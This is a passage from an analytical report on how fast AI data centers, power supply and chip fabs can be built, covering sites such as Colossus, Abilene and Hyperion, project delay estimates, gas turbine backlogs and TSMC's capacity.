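| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024, on cleared land | None by late November 2026 | 1,117 MW after 48 months (projection) |

**Colossus 1** is the usual example of how fast a data center can be built. Elon Musk's xAI had its first 100,000 chips running after 122 days by the usual count, or 131 days by the dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (April 24 to September 2, 2024). But xAI converted a former Electrolux factory, so the foundations, frame and roof already existed, and the first phase drew only 139 MW.

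xAI also avoided the wait for grid power by bringing in mobile gas turbines, after utilities told it that connecting its first cluster would take years. Its permit covered 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The company built its own substation too, in 97 days instead of the utility's 12 to 18 months, according to the independent newsletter *The Factory That Changed Everything*. The newsletter's research partner says the first signs of the project appeared in land, company and permit records on December 1, 2023. If so, the widely cited 122 days cover less than half of the time between those first signs and the running chips.

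The site was also unfinished in September 2024. Crews connected a third substation and replaced the original chillers with cooling towers by February 2026, and during the change the computers' power dropped from 340 MW to 268 MW for some weeks. Colossus 1 is therefore good evidence that crews can equip an existing building in about four months, but it is little evidence of how fast anyone can build a campus from bare ground.

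**Colossus 2** was built the same way, at almost a gigawatt. xAI again started with an existing building, and it put the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators exempt trailer-mounted units from permits for up to a year. Civil rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026, and in May the NAACP asked a court to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The fastest route so far to a near-gigawatt campus has therefore depended on a permit exemption that opponents are challenging in court.

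**Abilene** is a better test of ordinary construction. It is the first site of Stargate, the $500 billion data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and the developer Crusoe is building it as eight buildings of 103 MW each. Thousands of people worked around the clock on the first two. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts both as finished 12 months after the frames started to rise, the fastest time the firm has measured. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* is more cautious and dates the second building's completion to December 2025, because Crusoe announced only that the first phase was live, and trucks and construction equipment were still around the second building.

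The next two buildings fell behind schedule. Crusoe started them in March 2025, and its permits gave March 2026 as the finish date. Epoch AI estimates that they began running in late May, but Cleanview still considered them offline in June. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates early November for the last two, extrapolating from how long an earlier building took. In April, according to its *Changelog*, it had expected them in July.

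Abilene also shows how building in phases can shorten a schedule. Epoch AI estimates that buildings 3 and 4 took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, the same as the first, so Crusoe did not get faster with practice. Building all eight in sequence would have taken more than ten years, but Crusoe overlapped them and they took about 29 months. Phasing also let the campus start with the power it had, because a 200 MW substation dating from 2022 was enough for the first two buildings while crews built one five times as large. The risk of overlapping is that builders repeat a mistake before they learn of it. In its first winter, the campus went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment.

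Amazon began an 18-building campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, around the same time and used grid power. By Cleanview's count, the campus passed a gigawatt of total power in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much.

At **Hyperion**, Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, buildings are being finished long before they have power. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated in late November 2026, reports that three of the nine buildings are structurally complete and several others have roofs, but no computers are running. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1.1 GW at the end of 2028 and 2.1 GW a year later, because the local utility plans to finish the site's gas plants on those dates. The projection could prove too slow if Meta found temporary power. Otherwise, finished shells will stand mostly unused for about two years. A shortage of builders isn't obviously the cause.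 According to Digital Watch Observatory's *Louisiana AI hub takes shape as Meta marks progress on Hyperion*, the site had about 3,700 construction workers a year into the project, and Meta expected 5,000 at the peak.

Among the three gigawatt-scale campuses, the time to reach about a gigawatt ranges from under 16 months at Colossus 2 to a projected four years at Hyperion, depending mostly on whether the builder already had a building and a source of power. This is one reason a single lead time for "a data center" is misleading. Some sites would also already be under construction when a takeoff began. Had one begun in May 2026, Abilene alone would have received about 600 MW over the following six months from decisions companies made years earlier.

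### How many projects are late

Two figures dominated the news in 2026, and neither means quite what the headlines suggested.

The claim that up to half of 2026's data centers would be late comes from a forecast published in February by Sightline Climate, a data firm. Sightline counted 140 large projects worldwide that were due in 2026, totaling at least 16 GW, and found only 5 GW under construction. It based its estimate that 30–50% would be delayed on 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects pushed back their dates without much notice, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that Sightline knew of just nine cancellations. Because builds take 12 to 18 months, the 11 GW not yet under construction could in principle still have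 arrived in 2026, but only if work accelerated dramatically.

Knuhtsen and colleagues criticized the number in June, after news outlets had turned it into a claim that half of the US projects faced delay or cancellation. They argue that Sightline mostly tracked large announced projects, many from inexperienced developers, and missed much of what was under construction. The two largest cloud companies alone were building more than the 5 GW that Sightline found. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that the big cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

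This is a strong reply to the idea that the buildout is collapsing, but a weaker one to the claim that developers miss their dates. SemiAnalysis had discounted unrealistic dates from the start, so its forecast could stay the same while many developers ran late.

The other figure, that about 40% of US projects are at risk of delay, comes from SynMax, a company that monitors construction by satellite. The Financial Times published it on April 16, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. SynMax looks for land clearing, foundations and first structures, then checks the images against permits, public statements and interviews. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* defines a delay as the gap between observed progress and the online date in a company's earnings guidance or in an industry data firm's records.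 The Financial Times reported that projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others were set to miss their dates by more than three months.

OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all denied the reported delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. In at least one of the disputed cases, how late the project is depends on which deadline is used. The report listed Oracle's and OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County as 1.4 GW due in the second half of 2026. In early April, construction had visibly started on only one of its ten buildings, and SynMax thought even that one would probably slip into 2027. But the developer, Vantage, had promised only to hand over the first building to the tenant in late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The project was perhaps a few months behind that promise. Epoch AI expected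 the whole campus in late 2028, about two years after the date in the report.

SynMax's figures for capacity are lower than its figure for projects. In January, its *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* expected 2026 to fall at least 4 GW, or about 18%, short of a 22.6 GW target. The targets for 2027 looked much less credible because nobody had cleared land for 79% of them. SynMax suspects that some companies use 2027 as a placeholder date. It also found several near-term projects running ahead of public expectations.

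Goldman Sachs has the longest baseline, in which about 72% of data centers due within four quarters opened on time. Its analysts expected about 60% of capacity to open on time over the coming year. By September, the bank expected only 50–60% of planned capacity to come online over two years, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Some of the shortfall is because developers file for several sites but intend to use only one.

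All of these figures compare construction with what developers promised. If developers promise to triple capacity but only double it, they are late, but compute still doubles. Nearly 6 GW of data centers came online worldwide in 2025, a record, and Sightline expected 2026 to beat it. In October 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledged the delays but found that construction starts were still climbing. Companies whose data centers are late can also rent computing capacity from others, though this doesn't add to the world's supply. Google, for instance, has agreed to pay about $920 million a month for 110,000 chips at Colossus 2.

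### What holds projects up

Published lists of the causes of delay disagree about labor. Goldman Sachs names supply chains and labor shortages as the most common reasons. Sightline's list, as Latitude Media reports it, includes power, equipment and local opposition but not labor. Construction executives told the Financial Times that their sites lacked electricians and pipefitters. None of these sources estimates how much delay a shortage of workers causes, and premise 3 of the construction argument would need such an estimate. Delays at individual projects are more informative, although they rarely have a single cause.

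**Equipment** causes much of the delay at sites already under construction. Core Scientific, which was building data centers in Denton, Texas, for the cloud provider CoreWeave, planned to begin delivery in the first half of 2025. It then had to redesign the site because Nvidia had changed its new chip system. Permit problems and bad weather added to the delay, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer also exploded. Sometimes one small part holds up a whole substation. Buyers currently wait three to five years for a particular insulated connector used inside large transformers.

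Hyperion is waiting for **power**. A new grid connection takes seven to ten years in several large cities. Projects that build their own power plants on site to avoid the grid can also be delayed, because those plants need fuel and permits.

**Permits and local opposition**, along with power supply problems, delayed Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Its developers designed two separate gas plants, each to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter federal air permit. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, the state postponed its decision from April to July 2026 and ordered a hearing. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but need the same gas. Meanwhile, a state agency had refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land,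 and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it in 2029.

Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks opposition to data centers, counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that stalled or were canceled in the first three months of 2026. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025, and the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, according to Fortune (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues say that nearly all the projects canceled because of opposition were still only plans, with no equipment on order. They were also unconcerned about moratoriums, or temporary freezes on new permits. The four Indiana counties they list had no data centers, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned.

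In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott temporarily halted approvals for new data centers in Texas (Thompson, 2026, *The next data center bottleneck isn't power. It's public support*). Texas has more of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks than any other state. The halt applies to new approvals, so it would affect capacity some years later. Projects that have already broken ground are generally more likely to finish, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*.

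Permitting delays do not depend on how many electricians there are or whether robots can replace them. A very capable AI might write better permit applications, but hearings and comment periods follow legal deadlines. The special economic zones in the AI 2027 scenario partly address this, because governments waive the rules there.

**Labor** shortages are the hardest cause of delay to identify from outside a project. Satellite images can show that chillers are missing from a roof, but not whether the factory shipped them late or the site had nobody to install them. The biggest builders can also spend more to get the workers they need, and at Abilene they paid inflated wages and housed workers on site. A shortage might then raise costs for the biggest builders and delay smaller projects that lose their crews.

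### Factory-built modules

Some builders respond to scarce site labor by moving work to factories. In a modular or prefabricated build, factory workers assemble and test large pieces of the data center, such as a complete electrical room, and trucks deliver them for site crews to connect. Factory workers can do this while other crews are still pouring foundations, so steps that normally happen in sequence overlap. Builders in China have done this for years. The practice is newer for AI data centers in the United States, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the companies that paid so much for labor at Abilene are among those turning to it.

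One well-documented case is a campus in Vineland, New Jersey, that the developer DataOne is building for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW building in four months, using precast concrete and extensive prefabrication. Late deliveries from a few suppliers extended the schedule to six months. The shell went up quickly, but the mechanical, electrical and plumbing work inside took far longer. DataOne delivered the first 25 MW around October, and in mid-December crews were still installing the chillers for the rest. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building was complete in January or February 2026, after 10 to 11 months.

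Even those dates may be too early. After the building's reported October start, SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over it and found cooling units installed on a uniformly cold roof, so no computers were running at that point.

Ten or eleven months is still fast by industry standards, but Crusoe finished its first building at Abilene, which has about twice the capacity, some 12 months after the frame started to rise. Most of the time prefabrication saved at Vineland seems to have been on the shell, which was never the slowest part. Late suppliers and the long installation delayed the rest. Because these two problems overlapped, we can't tell from this case whether more electricians and pipefitters would have finished the building sooner.

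## Power plants, grid connections and on-site generation

Hyperion's finished buildings cannot run until power is available. Whether a campus draws on the public grid or its own power plants, it depends on factories, regulators and crews that the data center's builder does not control.

### How a gigawatt reaches the chips

Generators in a power plant produce electricity at around 20,000 volts. A transformer at the plant raises this to several hundred thousand volts to reduce losses in the wires. Power equals voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the current to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth for the same power. At 345,000 volts, a common level for long-distance lines in the United States, carrying a gigawatt takes about 1,700 amps in each of a line's three conductors. At the 480 volts common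 inside large buildings, it would take about 1.2 million.

High-voltage lines carry the power to a substation near the campus, where large transformers lower the voltage. Smaller transformers beside each building lower it again. A new campus may need new equipment at every step, or some existing equipment may have spare capacity, as the 2022 substation did at Abilene.

### Gas turbines

Several of the largest new campuses, including Hyperion and both Colossus sites, rely on natural gas. In a gas plant, burning fuel spins a turbine that drives a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, producing roughly 50% more power from the same gas.

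Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and all three have sold years of production in advance. In August 2026, Jaffe (2026) put the order backlog at 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's largest models. The 220 GW total is more than four times the 47 GW of new AI data center power that the AI 2027 scenario needs in two years. Most of the backlog will not go directly to AI companies. Data center operators make up about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 customers for gas equipment, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

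GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog has grown much faster than its production capacity. The company had 62 GW under contract in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). Nine months later it had 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). It aimed to reach an annual output of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). If output rises evenly between those targets, GE Vernova will deliver about 113 GW by the end of 2030, nearly the whole backlog, which explains the 2031 delivery date. However, it shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate the backlog would last nearly ten years.

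Only 53 GW of the 116 GW were firm orders. The rest were slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule for a project that may never go ahead. Some reservations will probably lapse, but many seem serious, since customers turned 10 GW of them into firm orders in that quarter alone.

Factory capacity sets the lead time for gas turbines, and manufacturers have reason to add it carefully. They expanded for a boom in American gas plants around 2000, and orders then collapsed. Siemens Energy's executives now say high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Mitsubishi, whose finance chief pointed to strong US demand, plans to double its manufacturing capacity (Penrod 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). Among smaller manufacturers, Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US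 market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*), and South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in US turbine orders.

The turbine shortage has raised prices. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. A lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund said turbine costs and shortages were already making gas plants more expensive and slower to build (DiGangi, 2026, *Fossil fuel generation pipeline rebounds while new clean generation slows*).

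Higher turbine prices alone are unlikely to stop AI companies. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the computers for the largest training runs of 2030 will cost about $200 billion and need about 10 GW, or $20 billion per gigawatt. A gas plant costs somewhat more than $2 billion per gigawatt. If the turbine accounts for a third of that, a 50% increase in its price would equal less than 2% of the cost of the computers.

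AI companies can therefore outbid almost anyone for a place in the queue for turbines. Utilities value those places too. *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines* (Howland, 2026) reports that American Electric Power, a utility with customers in 11 states, has secured 13 GW of turbines, which its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, called "a scarce resource". An AI company that bought a utility's place would get power sooner. Like moving chips from customers to research, this can speed up one company a great deal, but it does not increase the total supply.

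Pipefitters, welders, boilermakers and electricians take two to three years to build a large combined-cycle plant, but they can start much of that work before the turbine arrives. For a turbine ordered today, the plant's completion date therefore depends on when the factory delivers, and the crews have time to spare. A shortage of welders could matter much more for plants whose owners ordered turbines years ago.

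### Connections, lines and transformers

Before a new power plant or large customer can connect to the grid, the grid operator studies whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra power and what upgrades they need. Requests for this study form the interconnection queue.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 GW of power plants and batteries waiting for grid connections at the end of 2024, nearly twice the capacity of all existing US power plants. Most of it will never be built; about 13% of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024. Many developers file requests partly to learn what a connection would cost, and their requests slow down the serious ones. Projects that opened in 2023 had typically requested a connection about five years earlier.

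Data centers also wait to connect to the grid as customers, for up to ten years in some large cities. Signed contracts are a better measure of their demand than requests are, and they are also growing. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, had contracts with large customers for 17 GW by August 2026 (Lutz, 2026, *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*).

If the upgrade includes a long transmission line, permits usually take longer than construction. SunZia, a 550-mile line that carries 3 GW of wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, is an extreme example. Its developers proposed it in 2006, broke ground in 2023 and planned to finish in 2026. Even if robots had built the whole line in a week, it would have been finished only about three years earlier. Shorter lines on existing routes need fewer permits, so construction work accounts for more of their delay.

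Substations are quicker to build, and xAI built one in 97 days. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025, so faster crews can't fully explain xAI's speed. The company presumably found transformers that a factory had already made or that another buyer had ordered.

The wait for transformers is long partly because the factories that make them are short of skilled workers, so hiring more electricians at the data center would not shorten it. Manufacturers design most large units for a particular site, and workers wind much of the copper coil by hand. The cores also need a special steel that few mills produce, and some small parts, such as the insulated connectors, are even scarcer.

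### Federal rules for large customers

In the United States, states regulate the sale of electricity to customers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. Utilities have mostly handled data center connections under their own procedures and state rules, which differ widely.

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write a national procedure for connecting customers above 20 MW directly to transmission lines. Under the proposal, these customers would pay for all the grid upgrades they cause. Those that agreed to cut their use on request could have their connection requests studied much faster, perhaps within 60 days. State regulators objected that the plan would take over part of their job. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM, which runs the largest US grid and serves northern Virginia's data centers, to write rules for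 data centers that share a site with a power plant. The rules must include options for customers that need less from the transmission network.

Faster grid connection studies would help most where the grid already has spare capacity. Elsewhere, the utility still needs transformers, permits and crews after the study ends. A rule that favors flexible customers matters more than a shorter study deadline because it reduces the number of upgrades the grid needs.

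### Ways around the grid

Many developers now plan to generate their own power. In August 2026, NRG Energy announced its first "Bring Your Own Power" project, a 1.2 GW combined-cycle plant in Texas backed by a 15-year contract (Patel 2026, *The POWER Interview*). A plant like this can avoid some of the wait for transmission upgrades, but it still needs large turbines. It also shifts work from lineworkers to pipefitters and welders without reducing the total much.

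Smaller machines, like xAI's trailer-mounted gas turbines, are much faster to install. Many of these turbines derive from jet engines, and each produces tens of megawatts or less. GE Vernova sold 61 jet-derived turbines in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 52 large ones. Other developers use piston engines that burn gas. Both kinds arrive from the factory nearly complete, so site crews mostly set them on foundations and connect pipes and cables. This probably saves skilled labor on site, though a gigawatt can require dozens of machines, plus spares for breakdowns.

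The extra cost is mainly fuel. A small turbine turns less than 40% of the energy in gas into electricity, while the best combined-cycle plants exceed 60%, so it burns at least 50% more gas for the same power. Small turbines also cause more local air pollution, which is why permits have become the main risk. Besides the existing lawsuits, the combined xAI and SpaceX company faced a possible $6.1 million fine over construction at its Mississippi site and another court case over the turbines, ServerNews reported. The company could easily pay the fine, but a court order to switch off the turbines would stop the computers.

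Fuel cells avoid most of the pollution because they turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Oracle switched to them at Project Jupiter. Bloom Energy, the leading US maker, said in 2025 that it had supplied Oracle with a working system in 55 days. That was one installation, and larger ones would take longer. Fuel cells arrive in factory-built cabinets, so they need less site work than a turbine plant. But they cost more to buy, owners must replace the cells every few years, and they still need a gas pipeline, as at Jupiter.

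Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, pipeline or turbine, and crews can install them in a year or two. But supplying a constant gigawatt takes at least 4 GW of panels even in a sunny place, which would cover roughly 40 square miles, and enough batteries to run through the night. Batteries are also useful without solar because they can keep a campus running for a few hours when the grid operator asks it to draw less power.

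Restarting closed nuclear plants is cheap by the standards of nuclear power but can't be repeated often. Owners have set out to restart three US reactors: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and the undamaged unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. Constellation, which owns the Pennsylvania reactor, expected to spend about $1.6 billion to restart the 835 MW unit, close to the price of a gas plant of the same size. The work took years of planning and needs specialists in nuclear repair, even though most of the plant already exists. Together the three reactors would supply about 2.2 GW, less than OpenAI's planned 3.2 GW campus near Savannah, Georgia.

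The Savannah campus will also try the option that needs the least construction, which is using less power when demand peaks. Utilities size the grid for the few hours a year when people use the most power, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. OpenAI's contract with Southern lets the utility call for a 1 GW reduction at peak times, the first such term Southern has put in a data center contract. If Southern called for that reduction 100 hours a year, the campus would lose about 0.4% of its electricity, which would be well worth it for a connection even a few months earlier.

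Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing US grid could serve 76 GW of new large customers if those customers gave up an average of 0.25% of their maximum yearly use. The estimate compares total demand with total generation and does not model every local line, so some sites would still need upgrades. Even a third of that would exceed the capacity added by several years of new gas plants. Flexible demand needs almost no construction workers, except to install batteries or backup generators, but the company has to be willing to pause some of its computing. Pausing is easier for research experiments than for a service that customers are using.

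### New capacity in the United States and China

China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to official figures, about ten times the 53 GW that US developers added. The US total was the country's highest since 2002.

The figures overstate the gap in usable electricity because about four-fifths of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated output. Growth in electricity use is a more informative comparison. China's use rose by about 5%, or roughly 500 terawatt-hours, in 2025. That averages 57 GW over the year, almost as much as the 62 GW that Dean expects all the world's AI data centers to draw in 2027. US use grew by around 2%, or about 10 GW on average. By this measure, China is adding supply between five and six times as fast as the US.

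China's power plant construction is fairly strong evidence that human crews can build faster than the American pace, since Chinese crews used ordinary equipment. But China also had a larger and more experienced workforce, factories that produce most of the world's solar panels, and a government that approves power lines and plants quickly. The United States couldn't copy all of that within a year or two, the period that matters in a fast takeoff.

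China has cheap, plentiful electricity, but the United States still has far more AI compute, largely because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

### Epoch AI's case that power need not stop growth before 2030

Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that AI's use of power could keep growing on trend until 2030. The power needed for the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.1 each year, and the biggest runs already used more than 100 MW. On that trend, the largest run of 2030 would need about 10 GW, which only the largest power plants produce.

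Epoch AI concluded that the largest training runs should reach at least several gigawatts, though it said that runs beyond a few gigawatts might prove logistically impossible by 2030. It gave two reasons to expect growth to continue. Companies had begun to split training runs among several data centers, so no single site would need 10 GW. They could also get power quickly from solar panels with batteries or from off-grid gas plants.

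The 10 GW figure depends on how much power the largest run used in 2025. If it used 100 MW and power grew 2.1 times a year, the largest run in 2030 would use only about 4 GW. Reaching 10 GW at that rate requires a 2025 run of about 240 MW. The table works back from 10 GW and compares the trend with single campuses.

| Year | Largest training run on the trend | One large campus that year |
|---|---|---|
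| 2025 | 0.24 GW | Colossus 1, 0.34 GW |
| 2026 | 0.5 GW | Colossus 2, 0.95 GW |
| 2028 | 2.3 GW | Hyperion, 1.1 GW (projection) |
| 2029 | 4.8 GW | Hyperion, 2.1 GW (projection) |

The forecast has held up well so far. In 2026, single campuses had nearly twice the power that the trend requires, although companies also use them for experiments and serving customers. After 2026, Hyperion falls behind the trend. A campus as large as Savannah could keep up with the trend through 2028 if it opened in time. After that, companies would have to train across several sites, as Epoch AI expected.

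Epoch AI's forecast for total AI power use looks too low. It assumes that AI data centers used 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and that their use doubles every year, reaching 640 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 2.4% of world demand. But seven doublings of 10 make 1,280, so the forecast seems to be one doubling short. Later estimates for the United States also suggest higher demand. The Electric Power Research Institute, a utility research group, said in February 2026 that data centers could account for up to 17% of US electricity demand in 2030, according to Martucci. At today's total demand, that would be an average of about 80 GW, compared with 73 GW for AI worldwide in Epoch AI's forecast, though the institute's figure also includes ordinary data centers.

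The grid has coped with the growth so far. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, found no region at high risk of shortages in summer 2026. It also reports that analysts called this a reprieve before more data centers arrive by 2030.

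Off-grid gas is now the weakest part of Epoch AI's case. When Epoch AI published its forecast, GE Vernova's backlog was about half its mid-2026 size. A large turbine ordered from GE Vernova today will arrive in 2031, after the forecast ends, so nearly all the large turbines running in 2030 will come from orders already placed. If a takeoff began in 2027, AI companies could buy other customers' places in line, install smaller machines and agree to cut their power use at peak times. They would have far more money than utilities to do this, but for several years they would mostly be competing for turbines that factories already planned to make.

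## Chip factories and the machines inside them

A data center with power adds no compute until its chips arrive, and a few factories, called fabs, make nearly all of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD and most other designers of AI chips. It makes them on silicon discs called wafers, which are 30 centimeters across and each hold many chips.

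TSMC could give AI customers more wafers without building anything. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October earnings call. If TSMC stopped serving phones, cars and everything else, its high-performance computing output could grow by about half. In Dean's forecast, the area of AI chips that factories produce grows by a factor of 1.65 each year, so the switch would cover about nine months of growth. It might cover less, because some of the capacity now serving other customers is too old for AI chips, or more, because the category also includes ordinary processors. TSMC could make the switch only once, and further growth would require more fabs or more output from existing ones.

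One fab can supply many data centers, though. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If half of them work, a fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month produces about 9 million chips a year, equal to more than half of the world's AI compute in January 2026. At the 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that Dean's figures imply, those chips would draw about 13 GW, as much as some 13 campuses the size of Abilene. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to build, and a single large campus can also employ thousands. Even allowing for memory and packaging plants, fabs probably need only a small share of the tradespeople in an AI buildout, and they matter more because they take so long to build.

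### What is scarce in late 2026

In January 2026, TSMC's managers called the company's wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electricity, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. They had forecast that revenue from AI chips would grow by 55–60% a year for five years, which would make it about ten times as large. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said growth would be stronger than that but gave no new number.

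TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on expansion in 2026 and has nearly 20 fabs under construction. Wei told analysts that customers' forecasts add up to an impossibly high total, so the company discounts them when deciding how much to build. It has also sent teams to check that American data centers are getting built and powered, so that its chips don't end up in storage. Delays in building or powering data centers could therefore slow fab expansion too, although 张 reports that the teams came back satisfied.

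**Advanced packaging**, which Dean had expected to limit chip production, is also in short supply. In July, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and welcomed a competing technology that might meet some of the demand. Packaging, testing and mask-making together get only 10–20% of the company's budget, so the shortage looks cheaper to fix than a shortage of wafers. TSMC is already turning sugarcane fields in southern Taiwan into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026).

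High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The evidence of a shortage is indirect but fairly strong. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked about envying a memory company's 86% gross margin when TSMC's own was 68%. Margins that high usually mean that buyers are bidding for a limited supply.

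**Lithography machines** use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that leading-edge chips require. In July, TSMC's finance chief expected no bottlenecks in the company's expansion because it plans with its suppliers well in advance. By October, the same executive described the supply of tools as tight. According to an analyst on TSMC's call, ASML announced in July that it would expand EUV capacity for 2028. That expansion would do little for fabs that open before then.

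### How a company builds a fab

A fab needs a large site with very little vibration, as much electricity as 50,000 homes and around five million gallons of water a day, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021). In the United States, it also needs air pollution permits before construction starts. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* adds that federal funding can trigger a separate environmental review. These permits can delay a company that is otherwise ready to build. TSMC started its third Arizona fab within hours of receiving a permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

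SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, divides the construction of a chip factory into three phases. The first uses the same trades as building a data center's shell, from machine operators to ironworkers, and the work is much the same, except that the floors are heavier to damp vibration.

The second phase, fit-out, is much harder. Most of an Intel fab's volume supports the cleanroom, the filtered-air space where the chips are made. Sheet-metal workers install the ducts and filters, and electricians run the power. Pipefitters and welders install lines for ultrapure water, gases and corrosive chemicals, often in a basement below the cleanroom. A bad weld can contaminate wafers or leak toxic chemicals, so these welders need more training than most, and inspectors test their work closely. The construction company JE Dunn describes four levels of cleanliness that crews move through as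 they work. JE Dunn also mounts much of the piping on racks in a factory, which saves labor on site.

In the third phase, riggers and millwrights move in the tools. A typical fab has about 1,200 tools, by Intel's count. A single EUV machine fills 40 freight containers, which travel on three cargo planes and 20 trucks. Pipefitters and electricians connect each tool, and engineers from its manufacturer calibrate it. This phase needs both the building trades and a small group of specialists who have installed the same machines elsewhere.

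TSMC then runs test wafers, and each customer certifies its own designs on the new production line. Engineers spend months raising the yield, the share of chips that work. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. At 0.3 defects per square centimeter, about 74% of one-square-centimeter phone chips would work, but only 9% of AI chips with eight times the area. Cutting defects to 0.1 raises these yields to 90% and 45%, which increases the output of working phone chips by about a fifth and that of AI chips about fivefold. Real losses are smaller than in this model, because designers include spare circuits and sell chips with a few faulty parts switched off. Still, a new fab can open long before it reaches full output of AI chips.

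### Adding tools or building new

Epoch AI estimates that a significant upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years. Tools take 12–18 months to arrive, and installation and yield improvement take the rest. It estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including planning and permits.

The cheapest way to add capacity is to convert existing equipment. TSMC is adapting tools from its older 5-nanometer process to its 3-nanometer one, moving work between production lines and getting more wafers from each factory. (These names mark generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.) These changes need few construction workers, but each conversion leaves less capacity for older chips.

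A new building next to an existing fab falls in between. In October 2026, TSMC said it would build one more 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. The company may have started preparations earlier, and the date is still a target. But the site, suppliers, experienced crews and a mature process are already in place. If the schedule holds, Epoch AI's figure of four to five years would be too long for a fab of this kind.

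If a takeoff starts suddenly, a company that already has an empty factory shell needs to wait only for tools. As with gas turbines, most of that wait depends on the toolmakers' factories.

### Build times in different countries

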